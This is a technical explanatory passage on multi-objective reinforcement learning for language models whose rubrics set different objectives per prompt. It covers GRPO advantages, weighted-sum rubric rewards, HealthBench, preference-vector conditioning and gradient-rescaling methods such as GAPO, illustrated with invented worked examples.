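# Multi-objective reinforcement learning for language models when each prompt sets its own objectives

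## What does it mean for each prompt to set its own objectives?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring procedure returns a number called the reward, and an update makes the actions that scored well more likely. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each action receives several scores, one per objective, and the trainer has to decide how to trade them off.

A language model's action is the text it writes in reply to a prompt. Researchers increasingly score that text against a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or another language model wrote for that one prompt. An objective is anything that trainers score responses on and want training to improve, so each criterion in a rubric is an objective. A medical question and a request for a letter therefore have different objectives, and often different numbers of them. Researchers developed most multi-objective methods for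 a list of objectives that is the same for every prompt.

### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The product of these probabilities along a response is the probability of the whole response. During training the model goes by the name of policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. A response sampled from it is a rollout. Training looks for the parameters that make the expected reward as high as possible:

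$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $r(x,y)$ its reward. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so trainers estimate the gradient from samples. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard derivation, which shows that the gradient of $J$ equals the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the reward times the gradient of the response's log-probability. In practice, trainers sample some responses, score them, and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its score.

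Raw rewards are a noisy signal for this. If every response to an easy prompt earns between 0.8 and 0.9, the update tries to make every sampled response more likely, even the worst. Subtracting a baseline, roughly the reward the policy usually earns on that prompt, reduces this noise. The baseline doesn't change the expected gradient as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled response, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, so an equal push on every response averages out to zero. The reward minus the baseline is the simplest form of an advantage, which sets how much the update makes a response more or less likely.

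An older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, usually about as large as the policy, which learns to predict rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, drops that network and takes the baseline from the policy's own attempts. One round goes like this:

1. The policy writes $G$ rollouts for the same prompt. These form the group.
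2. A scorer gives each rollout a reward, $r_1,\dots,r_G$.
3. The trainer computes the advantage of each rollout from the group's mean and standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of rollouts with a negative one. The next round samples from the changed policy.

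Two mechanisms limit the last step. The objective clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability so that one batch of samples cannot move the policy far, and a penalty term keeps the policy near a reference model, usually the one training started from. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts, while the rubric experiments below usually use groups of 16.

Three properties of the formula matter for rubrics. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so a response with one excellent paragraph and one bad one becomes more or less likely as a whole. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends only on how a response compares with others to the same prompt, so a good response among better ones gets a negative advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the differences, so rewards of 0.50, 0.50,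 0.50 and 0.52 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. If all rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *OR Else* (2026) notes that implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in that case.

### Rubrics, judges and the weighted sum

In *DeepSeekMath*, a trained reward model scored the responses. For mathematics and code, a program can often do this instead, by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. A question about a drug interaction can't be checked this way. For such questions, *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed scoring responses with a rubric specific to each prompt. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, each a written requirement that a response either meets or fails. A judge, itself a language model, reads the prompt, the response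 and a criterion, and returns 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not.

The judge's verdicts form a list of zeros and ones, while GRPO needs a single number. Turning several scores into one reward is called scalarisation. The usual choice is the weighted-sum reward:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,c_k(x,y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k}$$

$K$ is the number of criteria in the rubric, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $c_k(x,y)$ is the verdict on it. With equal weights, the formula reduces to the share of criteria met, which is the reward in *RubricArmor* (2026). With a single criterion that compares the answer with a known solution, it reduces to the program-checked reward used for mathematics and code, which Gunjal and colleagues therefore treat as a special case of their setting. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) calls adding up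 the points of the satisfied criteria a common approach, but proposes a different one.

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics, typically 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, using a reference answer as a guide. Each criterion got a label that set its weight: 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", 0.3 for "Optional" and 0.8 for "Pitfall". Pitfall criteria describe mistakes but are worded positively so that meeting them is always good, for instance that the response avoids misinformation.

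Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so a response that meets every criterion scores 1 on any prompt. Without the division, a rubric of twenty heavy criteria could be worth far more points than a rubric of three light ones, and raw totals would mostly reflect the rubric's length. Gunjal and colleagues give this as their reason for normalising. Scores on this common scale can still differ in meaning, since 0.5 may be a dangerous answer on one prompt and a slightly clumsy one on another.

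### A worked example

The following two prompts, with their criteria and verdicts, are invented.

In prompt A, a user who takes a herbal supplement with blood-pressure medicine asks whether that is safe. The rubric has three criteria: "states the interaction correctly" (weight 5), "asks which medicine" (weight 3) and "uses plain language" (weight 2). In prompt B, a user asks for a short letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. The rubric has two criteria, each with weight 1: "stays under 150 words" and "asks for a repair by a named date".

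The policy writes four rollouts for Prompt A, and the judge returns these verdicts:

| Rollout | States the interaction correctly (5) | Asks which medicine (3) | Uses plain language (2) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.22 |

The group mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation about 0.287, so the first rollout gets (0.5 − 0.55) / 0.287, or about −0.17. (This standard deviation divides by the number of rollouts. Some implementations divide by one less, which would shrink all four advantages by the same factor, about 0.87.)

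The update treats rollouts 3 and 4 sensibly, but its treatment of the first two is harder to defend. Rollout 1 gets the interaction right, but uses technical language and doesn't ask about the medicine. Rollout 2 is friendly and asks the right question, but gets the interaction wrong. Their verdicts differ on every criterion, yet they earn the same reward and the same advantage, so training makes the correct response and the incorrect one slightly less likely, by the same amount.

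The tie follows from the rubric author's choice of weights, which were 5 for correctness and 3 and 2 for the other two criteria. Raising the weight for correctness to 6 would break the tie, but rollout 1 would then have 6 points in a group whose average is also 6, so its advantage would be zero and the update would do nothing to encourage it. Small changes in weights chosen by feel decide which behaviour gets reinforced, and once the points are summed, the total does not show which criterion a rollout failed.

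The example also shows that dividing by the total weight has almost no effect on the advantages under GRPO. Prompt A's raw points are 5, 5, 10 and 2. Without dividing them by 10, the advantage formula still gives −0.17, −0.17, 1.57 and −1.22, because the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor as the rewards. Only the tiny constant in the denominator keeps the cancellation from being exact. The division still matters when someone averages rewards over many prompts to follow a training run or report a score, and in any variant that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In such a variant, without the division by total weight, a perfect answer to Prompt A would count for 10 points and a perfect letter for 2.

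### HealthBench, the standard case

Much of the evidence on rubric training comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares HealthBench with its own Chinese medical benchmark, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 acts as the judge. The conversations are largely model-generated.

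Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe the scoring in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, a paper that mainly evaluates their own company's medical assistant. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for criteria that describe undesirable behaviour. The score is the sum of the points for all criteria met, divided by the total positive points available, and then clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

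One of their cases shows why the denominator leaves out the negative points. A clinician writes that a haemophilia patient is still bleeding into a joint after treatment and has falling blood pressure. Four criteria apply: telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two (+10), failing to direct the user to emergency help (−10), mentioning fluids (+7) and giving a specific dose for factor replacement (+8). The response mentioned fluids but gave no dose and did not tell the user to call for help. It scores 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, which the rule clips to 0. If the denominator were the sum of all four values, 15, a flawless response would score 25/15, or about 1.67. The weighted-sum formula above works only if the weights are positive or if pitfalls are worded positively, as Gunjal and colleagues do.

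HealthBench also assigns each criterion to one of five classes. Accuracy covers factual correctness and appropriate expressions of uncertainty. Completeness is about whether anything essential is missing. Context awareness is about whether the response suits the user's situation and asks for missing details. Communication quality covers clarity and structure, and instruction following is about whether the response does what the user specifically requested. Separately, HealthBench sorts the conversations into seven themes, such as emergency referrals and global health.

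OpenAI built the dataset for evaluation, but researchers soon trained on it. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained on 4,000 randomly chosen conversations and kept 1,000 for testing. *Health-SCORE* (2026) builds rewards for another training method from the same physicians' criteria. Rubrics outside medicine also vary in length. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a training run on 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, a test of how well models follow complex instructions, with 4 to 9 criteria per prompt and 7.4 on average. These prompts came from the most uniform of AdvancedIF's three categories, which the experimenters chose partly for its uniformity.

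### From one fixed list to a list per prompt

The older arrangement uses a fixed objective set, meaning that every prompt has the same objectives. Suppose a developer scores every response on helpfulness, harmlessness and brevity. The judge returns three numbers in the same order for every prompt. In a table with one row per response, each column therefore means the same thing in every row. The developer can average the harmlessness column, notice that the average is falling, and give harmlessness more weight.

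Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, place the two arrangements on one scale. Constitutional AI, which uses a written set of principles, including helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, to guide the feedback on all inputs, is at one end. Rubrics made for a single prompt are at the other. Shan and Shao define a constitution as a distribution over criteria before the prompt is seen, $P(\mathcal{R})$, and a rubric as a draw from the distribution given the prompt, $P(\mathcal{R}\mid x)$. They say this is a way to organise the literature; few of the systems they cover actually do Bayesian updating.

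A fixed list of criteria is more convenient, so criteria specific to each prompt should train better models to justify their use. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of HealthBench and testing it on 1,000 of the benchmark's conversations. The model scored 0.290 when trained with a fixed set of generic criteria and 0.372 when trained with prompt-specific rubrics. In those runs, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. A separate set of runs, on other medical prompts, used the weighted sum instead. There, the generic criteria led to a score of 0.247, and the prompt-specific rubrics led to 0.256 or 0.298, depending on which model had written them. The size of the gain therefore varies a good deal with the set-up. HealthBench also grades against prompt-specific criteria, which may favour a model trained on such criteria.

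Lan and colleagues name two ways in which per-prompt rubrics differ from a fixed objective set. First, the reward vector, the list of scores that one response receives, varies in length. Prompt A above yields three scores and Prompt B yields two. Second, the $k$-th score measures something different on each prompt. The first score is for medical correctness on Prompt A and for keeping to a word limit on Prompt B. The real rubrics that Lan and colleagues reproduce from HealthBench vary in the same ways. One is for a question much like Prompt A, about a herbal supplement and blood-pressure medication, and has two criteria worth 5 and 4 points. Another is for an emergency physician's question about updated guidelines for cardiac arrest. Its first criterion is that the response gives the right depth for chest compressions, and its accuracy criteria alone add up to 66 points.

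The difference in meaning is harder to remove than the difference in length. A trainer could equalize the lengths by padding short rubrics with empty entries or by writing the same number of criteria for every prompt. ClinConsensus (Zheng et al.) takes the second approach, with exactly 30 criteria for each of its 2,500 cases, but a given position in the vector still refers to different criteria in different cases. Roughly 42% of the criteria occur in a single case, and about 60% occur in at most 20. The remaining criteria, mostly about communication and safety, recur more widely, so some per-prompt objectives are the usual fixed objectives at different positions in the vector.

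Lan and colleagues conclude from these two differences that conventional multi-objective methods "cannot be directly applied" to rubric rewards, because the number and meaning of the objectives change from prompt to prompt. In their view, treating raw criteria as fixed objectives would leave the space of objectives ill-defined. Their claim covers methods that train one model to serve many different trade-offs, methods that rescale the gradient of each objective, and methods that normalise each reward separately before adding them up. They support it only by argument. Their experiments compare the weighted sum with their own method, which trains on one shared class of criteria at a time, and do not test any of these older methods on raw rubrics.

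The argument above does not apply to every multi-objective method. GRPO with a weighted-sum reward can handle several objectives even when the rubric changes between prompts, because it only compares rollouts that answer the same prompt and therefore face the same criteria. In the group for Prompt A, entry 1 means medical correctness for all four rollouts. Problems can arise only when a method carries something tied to entry $k$ from one prompt to the next, such as a weight, a running average or a gradient. Suppose a trainer keeps one adjustable weight per entry and raises the first because the policy keeps getting drug interactions wrong. On Prompt B, that same weight would push the policy to keep its letters under 150 words.

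## Why can't the model simply be given a preference vector?

Users want different trade-offs from the same assistant. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of children, who need a very safe assistant, and chemists, who know the hazards and care more about helpfulness. A developer can accommodate such differences without fixing one trade-off in training, by training a single model that takes a preference vector as an input. This vector is a list with one weight for each objective in a fixed set. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the set of all such vectors is called the simplex.

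If the method worked for rubrics, a developer could pass each rubric's weights to the model in the same way.

### One model for every trade-off

Let $J_m(\pi)$ be the average score of policy $\pi$ on objective $m$ over all prompts. One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Suppose three policies score (0.9, 0.3), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.6) on harmlessness and helpfulness. The second policy dominates the third, but the first neither dominates the others nor is dominated by them. The Pareto front consists of the scores of all policies that no other policy dominates. Moving along the front to improve the score on one objective always lowers the score on another.

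Preference-vector conditioning trains a single model to reach every point on this front. The version that Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, use is typical:

1. The developer fixes $M$ objectives and a scorer for each.
2. The trainer draws a weight vector $w=(w_1,\dots,w_M)$ from the simplex.
3. The model receives the prompt together with $w$, for instance as the prefix "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and writes a response.
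4. The scorers return $r_1,\dots,r_M$, and the reward is $w_1r_1+\dots+w_Mr_M$.
5. The update makes well-rewarded responses more likely for that prompt and that $w$. The trainer then draws new weights and repeats the process.

The quantity that training maximises is the average weighted score over both prompts and preference vectors:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,J_m\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid w)\big)\Big]$$

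Here $p$ is the distribution from which the trainer draws the weights.

Maximising a weighted sum with all weights positive gives a policy on the front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. Whether varying the weights reaches the whole front is less certain. Zhong and colleagues prove that it does if the model can reach the maximum for every preference vector and can represent any distribution over responses. Under these assumptions, mixing two policies can give any weighted average of their scores, so the front has no inward curves that a weighted sum would miss. Zhong and colleagues consider the assumptions easy to satisfy, while Lee and colleagues call free mixing an idealisation for any single model.

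Conditioning a model on a preference vector is attractive in practice because it saves compute. Without it, each trade-off needs its own training run. Lee and colleagues needed 101.94 GPU hours to train a separate policy for each of eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness, but 8.95 hours to train one conditioned model.

### How the weights enter the model

*Panacea* puts the weights into the model's parameters. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and trains a small correction, called an adapter:

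$$W=W_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}+\sum_{i=1}^{m}s\,\lambda_i\,u_{k+i}v_{k+i}^{\top}$$

The first sum is the same for every trade-off. The second has one trained direction, $u_{k+i}v_{k+i}^{\top}$, for each of the $m$ objectives, and the user's weight $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly the model applies it. The scale $s$ is also trained. Zhong and colleagues' largest test used ten objectives, including being humorous, formal, concise and sycophantic. They compared methods by hypervolume, the volume of score space that a set of results dominates, measured from a reference point. *Panacea* reached 0.12, against 0.01 for Rewarded Soups, which trains one model per objective and averages their parameters, weighted by the user's preferences. This test used supervised fine-tuning on example responses, not reinforcement learning.

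*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead writes a target score for each objective into the prompt and trains the model by supervised fine-tuning, using about 10% of the GPU hours of its reinforcement-learning baseline. At inference, a separate rule converts the user's preferences into target scores, which requires knowing the range of each reward.

Conditional Language Policy, a 2024 method by Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, keeps several copies of some parameters and mixes them according to the preference weights. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the mixing as acting on the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. That paper borrows such mechanisms to let a model vary its sensitivity to risk.

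Other methods build on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a reinforcement-learning step. The original multi-objective DPO needs a separate policy for each preference vector. A later online version writes the vector into the prompt, samples two responses and labels the one with the higher weighted score as better. Lee and colleagues could not get this version to spread its responses across the front on a 7-billion-parameter model. They attribute the failure to their set-up, since the online version's original experiments used a larger model, trained it for longer and updated all its parameters.

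### What current versions achieve

In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) place numbered reward markers, each followed by its weight, in front of the prompt. Their training objective combines the weighted reward with a penalty that applies when the average normalised scores differ too much from the preference vector. An algorithm sets the balance between the two terms at each step. They trained Llama-2-7B on two pairs of objectives, humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness, using eleven preference vectors.

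On humour and helpfulness, the model from He and colleagues reached a hypervolume of 14.176, compared with 6.692 for *Rewards-in-Context* and 6.769 for a set of separately trained policies. The gap was much smaller on harmlessness and helpfulness, where the hypervolumes were 10.220, 9.257 and 9.047 respectively. The comparison with the separate policies somewhat favours the conditioned model, because those policies covered only five weightings and extra points can only enlarge a hypervolume. On all three objectives together, the conditioned model reached 50.331, against 27.629 for *Rewards-in-Context*. The team tested six objectives only once, in a small navigation game without a language model.

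The penalty helps the weights control the trade-offs. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, He and colleagues scored how well the order of the weights matched the order of the resulting trade-offs, with 1 for a perfect match. The score fell from 0.96 to 0.56 when they removed the penalty.

Lee and colleagues address the choice of training weights. When they drew mostly even weights, the model covered the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness well but collapsed on humour and helpfulness, where drawing mostly lopsided weights worked better. No fixed choice suited both pairs. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore changes the distribution during training:

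$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

$J_w$ is the average score weighted by $w$, and $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ is a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters $\alpha$ determine where on the simplex draws are most likely to fall. Before each policy update, MAESTRO samples a few responses and shifts $\alpha$ to make draws more likely near weights where rewards are currently low. At some weights, though, two objectives may conflict so strongly that no policy could do well, so a low reward doesn't always indicate too little training.

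The experiments used LLaMA-2-7B and at most three objectives. These are the hypervolumes on BeaverTails, a dataset of largely harmful requests, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.590 | 8.867 |
| Bone Soups (merges several trained models) | 9.475 | 6.976 |
| *Panacea* | 7.717 | 4.464 |
| *Rewards-in-Context* | 6.603 | 4.547 |

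Lee and colleagues had to reimplement *Panacea* on their own base model, so its results are weaker evidence about the original method. On a summarisation task, MAESTRO and Bone Soups scored almost the same, at 1.478 and 1.470. The two objectives there, stating the main point and staying faithful to the source, hardly conflicted, so there was only a small Pareto front to cover.

### What goes wrong on Prompts A and B

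All of these methods start with a fixed set of objectives. A model with three weights would suit Prompt A, the question about the herbal supplement, but the letter in Prompt B needs only two weights, and a HealthBench conversation with the median number of criteria needs 11.

The bigger problem is that the meaning of each position changes between prompts. In *Panacea*, the direction for the first objective would have to make the model state a drug interaction correctly on Prompt A and keep a letter under 150 words on Prompt B, and training on either prompt would update the same parameters. In *One Model for All*, the marker for reward 1 is only a number, and the model learns what it stands for from which behaviour earns reward when that reward's weight is high. With rubrics, that behaviour would change from prompt to prompt.

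The model can't tell from the prompt which criterion each weight refers to, because rubrics don't always list their criteria in a predictable order. If they did, the model could learn that the first weight concerns accuracy in medical questions and length in letters. But Prompt A's rubric could just as well have listed plain language first, and the user's question doesn't show which order was chosen.

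Baseline estimation has the same problem. Both Lee et al. and He et al. train with PPO and give the model an extra output for each objective, which predicts the score on that objective. With rubrics, the same output would have to predict different qualities for different prompts.

A sampled weight vector also doesn't keep its meaning when the objectives change between prompts. Weights of (0.8, 0.2) on harmlessness and helpfulness describe a cautious assistant whatever the question. But on Prompt B, the same weights would mean that brevity matters four times as much as naming a repair date, which doesn't help the model answer a question about blood pressure.

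The Pareto front depends on a fixed list of objectives, because each $J_m$ is an average over prompts. If the first objective is whatever criterion comes first in a rubric, $J_1$ averages scores for correct drug advice with scores for short letters. A policy could then raise $J_1$ by writing shorter letters while its medical answers got worse. Each prompt still has its own front, which contains the best combinations of scores a policy can achieve on that prompt's criteria, but the fronts of different prompts have no common axes.

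This conclusion follows from how the methods work, but the experiments above do not test it because they all use fixed lists of at most ten objectives.

### Padding, masking and one slot per criterion

Padding short rubrics and masking the empty slots, so that they affect neither the input nor the reward, would make every preference vector the same length. But a given slot would still stand for different criteria on different prompts. Sorting the criteria by weight would put the most important one in slot 1 on every prompt, but the vector would still contain no information about what that criterion is.

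Long rubrics also have many possible trade-offs. Zhong and colleagues tested their ten-objective model on a grid of 715 preference vectors, with weights in steps of 0.25. A grid with the same steps for the 30 criteria of one ClinConsensus case would have 40,920 vectors.

To make the meaning stable, a developer could give every distinct criterion its own permanent slot in the vector. HealthBench alone would then need up to 48,562 slots. A criterion written for a single conversation would get a training signal only on that conversation, so the model couldn't learn what its weight does in general. If the trainer drew weights evenly over all the slots, the 11 criteria of a typical conversation would together receive about 0.02% of the total weight. *Panacea* would also run out of directions, because it pushes them to be orthogonal and Llama-2-7B's layers, at 4,096 numbers wide, have room for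 at most 4,096 orthogonal directions. Even with a larger model, a newly written rubric would contain criteria that have no slot.

Grouping similar criteria would reduce the number of slots, but the weights would then apply to the groups and no longer to single criteria.

### Describing the objectives in words

The numbered slots of a preference vector fail because the model has to learn what each slot means. Text can state the meaning directly, and a sentence such as "uses plain language" means the same thing anywhere in a list. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) criticised earlier methods for aligning models to predetermined objectives, and built *MetaAligner* around objectives described in text.

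MetaAligner is a separate model, trained by supervised fine-tuning to edit a finished response. Its training data consist of pairs of responses, labeled on each objective to show which response is better or that they are equal. For each pair, the procedure takes the objectives on which one response beats the other, shuffles their descriptions and puts them in an instruction to improve the weaker response on those objectives. The stronger response is the target. When each response wins on some objectives, the pair yields two examples, one in each direction. The number and order of objectives vary between examples, so the model has to use the descriptions and can't rely on positions.

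Yang, Liu and colleagues then tested objectives absent from training. They had MetaAligner edit LLaMA2-Chat-70B's responses to 2,700 queries for four trained objectives, then added six new ones to the instruction one at a time: specific, factual, readable, fair, repeat and length. GPT-4 compared the edited responses with reference responses from the dataset. With the 7-billion-parameter editor, adding "specific" raised the win rate on that objective by 25.17 percentage points. The gains for "factual" and "readable" were 14.5 and 17.5 points. With all ten objectives in the instruction, the average win rate on the six new ones was 48.5% for this editor and 61.25% for a 13-billion-parameter version. The smallest editor, with 1.1 billion parameters, improved little on most of them.

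These results suggest that a large enough model can act on a description it was not trained on. Some of the gain may be general improvement, since editing for one objective also raised the scores on others. But adding "fair" worsened the results on "readable" and "factual".

MAESTRO provides a second piece of evidence, this time from reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only its prefix, to name humour and helpfulness. They also ran the reverse test. The policy covered most of a front, and its scores spanned a range four to five times as wide as the base model's with the same prompts. Lee and colleagues conclude that it had learned to act on stated preferences in general. However, the test is narrow because both pairs include helpfulness. Their humour scorer also favours short, casual replies over long explanations, so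 a policy that had only learned to write less when the helpfulness weight is low could appear to understand "humour".

Neither experiment tests objectives as specific as the criteria in a HealthBench rubric. "Readable" and "factual" apply to almost any response, whereas a criterion about the right depth for chest compressions applies to very few. MetaAligner also lists the objectives to improve without weighting them by importance. A model that needs the criteria in its input still needs them after deployment, when a patient asking about a supplement has no rubric to supply. Putting the criteria in the prompt only during training avoids this last problem, but that is a different method, and it no longer lets users steer the model.

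### A rubric already has its weights

Preference-vector conditioning produces a range of responses for users who disagree about the trade-off between objectives. A rubric's author has already chosen the trade-off for that prompt and wants one good response, so the range would be unnecessary even with perfect descriptions.

On Prompt A, the weights 5, 3 and 2 correspond to the preference vector (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Sampling from the simplex would sometimes give (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) instead, with most of the weight on plain language. The four rollouts from the worked example would then earn these rewards:

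| Rollout | States the interaction correctly | Reward with the rubric's weights | Reward with (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | no | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | no | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The average in the last column is 0.7, so both rollouts with the wrong drug advice would have positive advantages, and training would make the model more likely to produce them whenever it receives those weights. A user might reasonably ask for more humour and less detail, but few would want a setting that trades away correct advice on drug interactions.

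Rollout 3 also shows that the criteria need not conflict, since it meets all three and earns the full reward under any weights. Lee and colleagues saw an extreme form of this on the summarisation task when they replaced one scorer with another whose rankings were almost unrelated to those for faithfulness. MAESTRO then gave nearly identical responses for every preference vector, because there was hardly any trade-off to control.

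The penalty in *One Model for All* fits rubrics even less well, because it pulls the normalised scores towards the weights. A weight of 0.2 on plain language sets how much that criterion counts if the response meets it, not how plain the language should be.

If a developer skipped the sampling and always gave the model the rubric's own weights, each prompt would appear with only one set of weights, and the model would get no examples of how a different set should change its answer. The weights would affect training through the reward, where the weighted sum already uses them.

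## Why do gradient rescaling and adaptive objective weights break down?

A developer who only wants one well-balanced model doesn't need to give it a preference vector to interpret. Instead, the trainer can measure progress on each objective and change how strongly that objective affects the update. Some methods compute a separate gradient for each objective and combine the gradients so that no objective dominates or gets worse. Others adjust the weights in the weighted sum during training. But both approaches need a reliable measurement for every objective, which is hard to get when an objective belongs to a single prompt.

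### Combining gradients so that no objective gets worse

Let $g_m$ be the gradient of $J_m$, the average score on objective $m$. The gradient points in the direction in parameter space that raises this score fastest. A small step in direction $d$ changes the score in proportion to the dot product $g_m\cdot d$, so the step lowers the score when the dot product is negative.

A hypothetical model has two parameters and two objectives, whose gradients are $g_1=(6,0)$ and $g_2=(-1,1)$. With equal weights, the update follows their average, (2.5, 0.5). Its dot product with $g_1$ is 15 and with $g_2$ is −2, so the step improves the first objective and harms the second.

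Multiple-gradient descent, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri introduced in 2012, avoids this by choosing the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m g_m\Big\|^2\qquad\text{with }\alpha_m\ge 0,\ \ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m=1$$

The weighted averages of two gradients form the line segment between them, and the solution is the point on that segment closest to zero. In the example, the weights are 0.16 and 0.84, so the direction is 0.16 · (6, 0) + 0.84 · (−1, 1) = (0.12, 0.84). Its dot product with each gradient is 0.72, so both scores rise by the same amount. If the shortest average is zero, no direction improves every objective at once, and the policy is called Pareto stationary. Every policy on the Pareto front is Pareto stationary, but so are some policies that are not on it.

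Equal progress on every objective is not always desirable. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that it lets an objective close to its best value hold back those with more room to improve. The shortest gradient also has the most influence on the update direction, and it often belongs to an objective that the model has nearly learned.

### Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization

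The method that Li and colleagues propose, GAPO, divides each gradient by a power of its own length before it solves the same problem:

$$\tilde g_m=\frac{g_m}{\|g_m\|^{p}},\qquad p=1\text{ or }2$$

With $p=1$, every gradient has length 1. With $p=2$, the long gradients become short and the short ones long. Li and colleagues prove that, for a small enough step, the improvement on each objective with a weight strictly between 0 and 1 is proportional to $\|g_m\|^p$. Objectives with large gradients, which they take to be the underdeveloped ones, therefore improve most. The rules give these results in the two-parameter example:

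| Rule | Direction | Change in objective 1 | Change in objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (2.5, 0.5) | 15 | −2 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | (0.12, 0.84) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | (0.15, 0.35) | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.36 | 0.02 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because a higher learning rate can make up for a short direction.

Li and colleagues tested GAPO on helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B with PPO on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Two existing reward models scored the responses, both in training and on the test set:

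| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| PPO on helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| PPO on harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, $p=1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, $p=2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

GAPO outperformed multiple-gradient descent on both objectives in two datasets. GPT-4o judged answers to separate prompts and rated $p=1$ clearly above $p=2$.

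The rescaling's contribution is harder to determine. With two objectives and $p=1$, GAPO adds the normalised gradients with equal weights, because the shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length always lies halfway between them. An appendix to the paper gives a different update that applies these weights to the original losses. With $p=1$, that would be an ordinary equal-weight sum, the rule that harms objective 2 in the example. The main comparison doesn't include fixed equal weights, so it can't show whether GAPO does better than they do.

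A variant called P-GAPO replaces the computed weights with a user's preferences and applies them to gradients scaled to length 1. It needs a separate training run for each preference vector. In most cases it beat an ordinary weighted reward when the preferences were fairly even (0.4 and 0.6), and it did slightly worse when they were lopsided (0.2 and 0.8).

Several other methods also assume a fixed objective set. Projection optimisation, as Lan and colleagues describe it, allows more general ways of combining objectives than a weighted sum and lets groups of users weight them differently. They cite another method, Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment (PAMA), for the criticism that a weighted sum is very sensitive to how people design the scores. In *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) train a separate copy of the model for each objective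 and merge the copies at regular intervals. Training only a random subset of the copies between merges can save compute, but the method still defines one copy per objective, which for rubrics would mean one per criterion.

### Changing the weights during training

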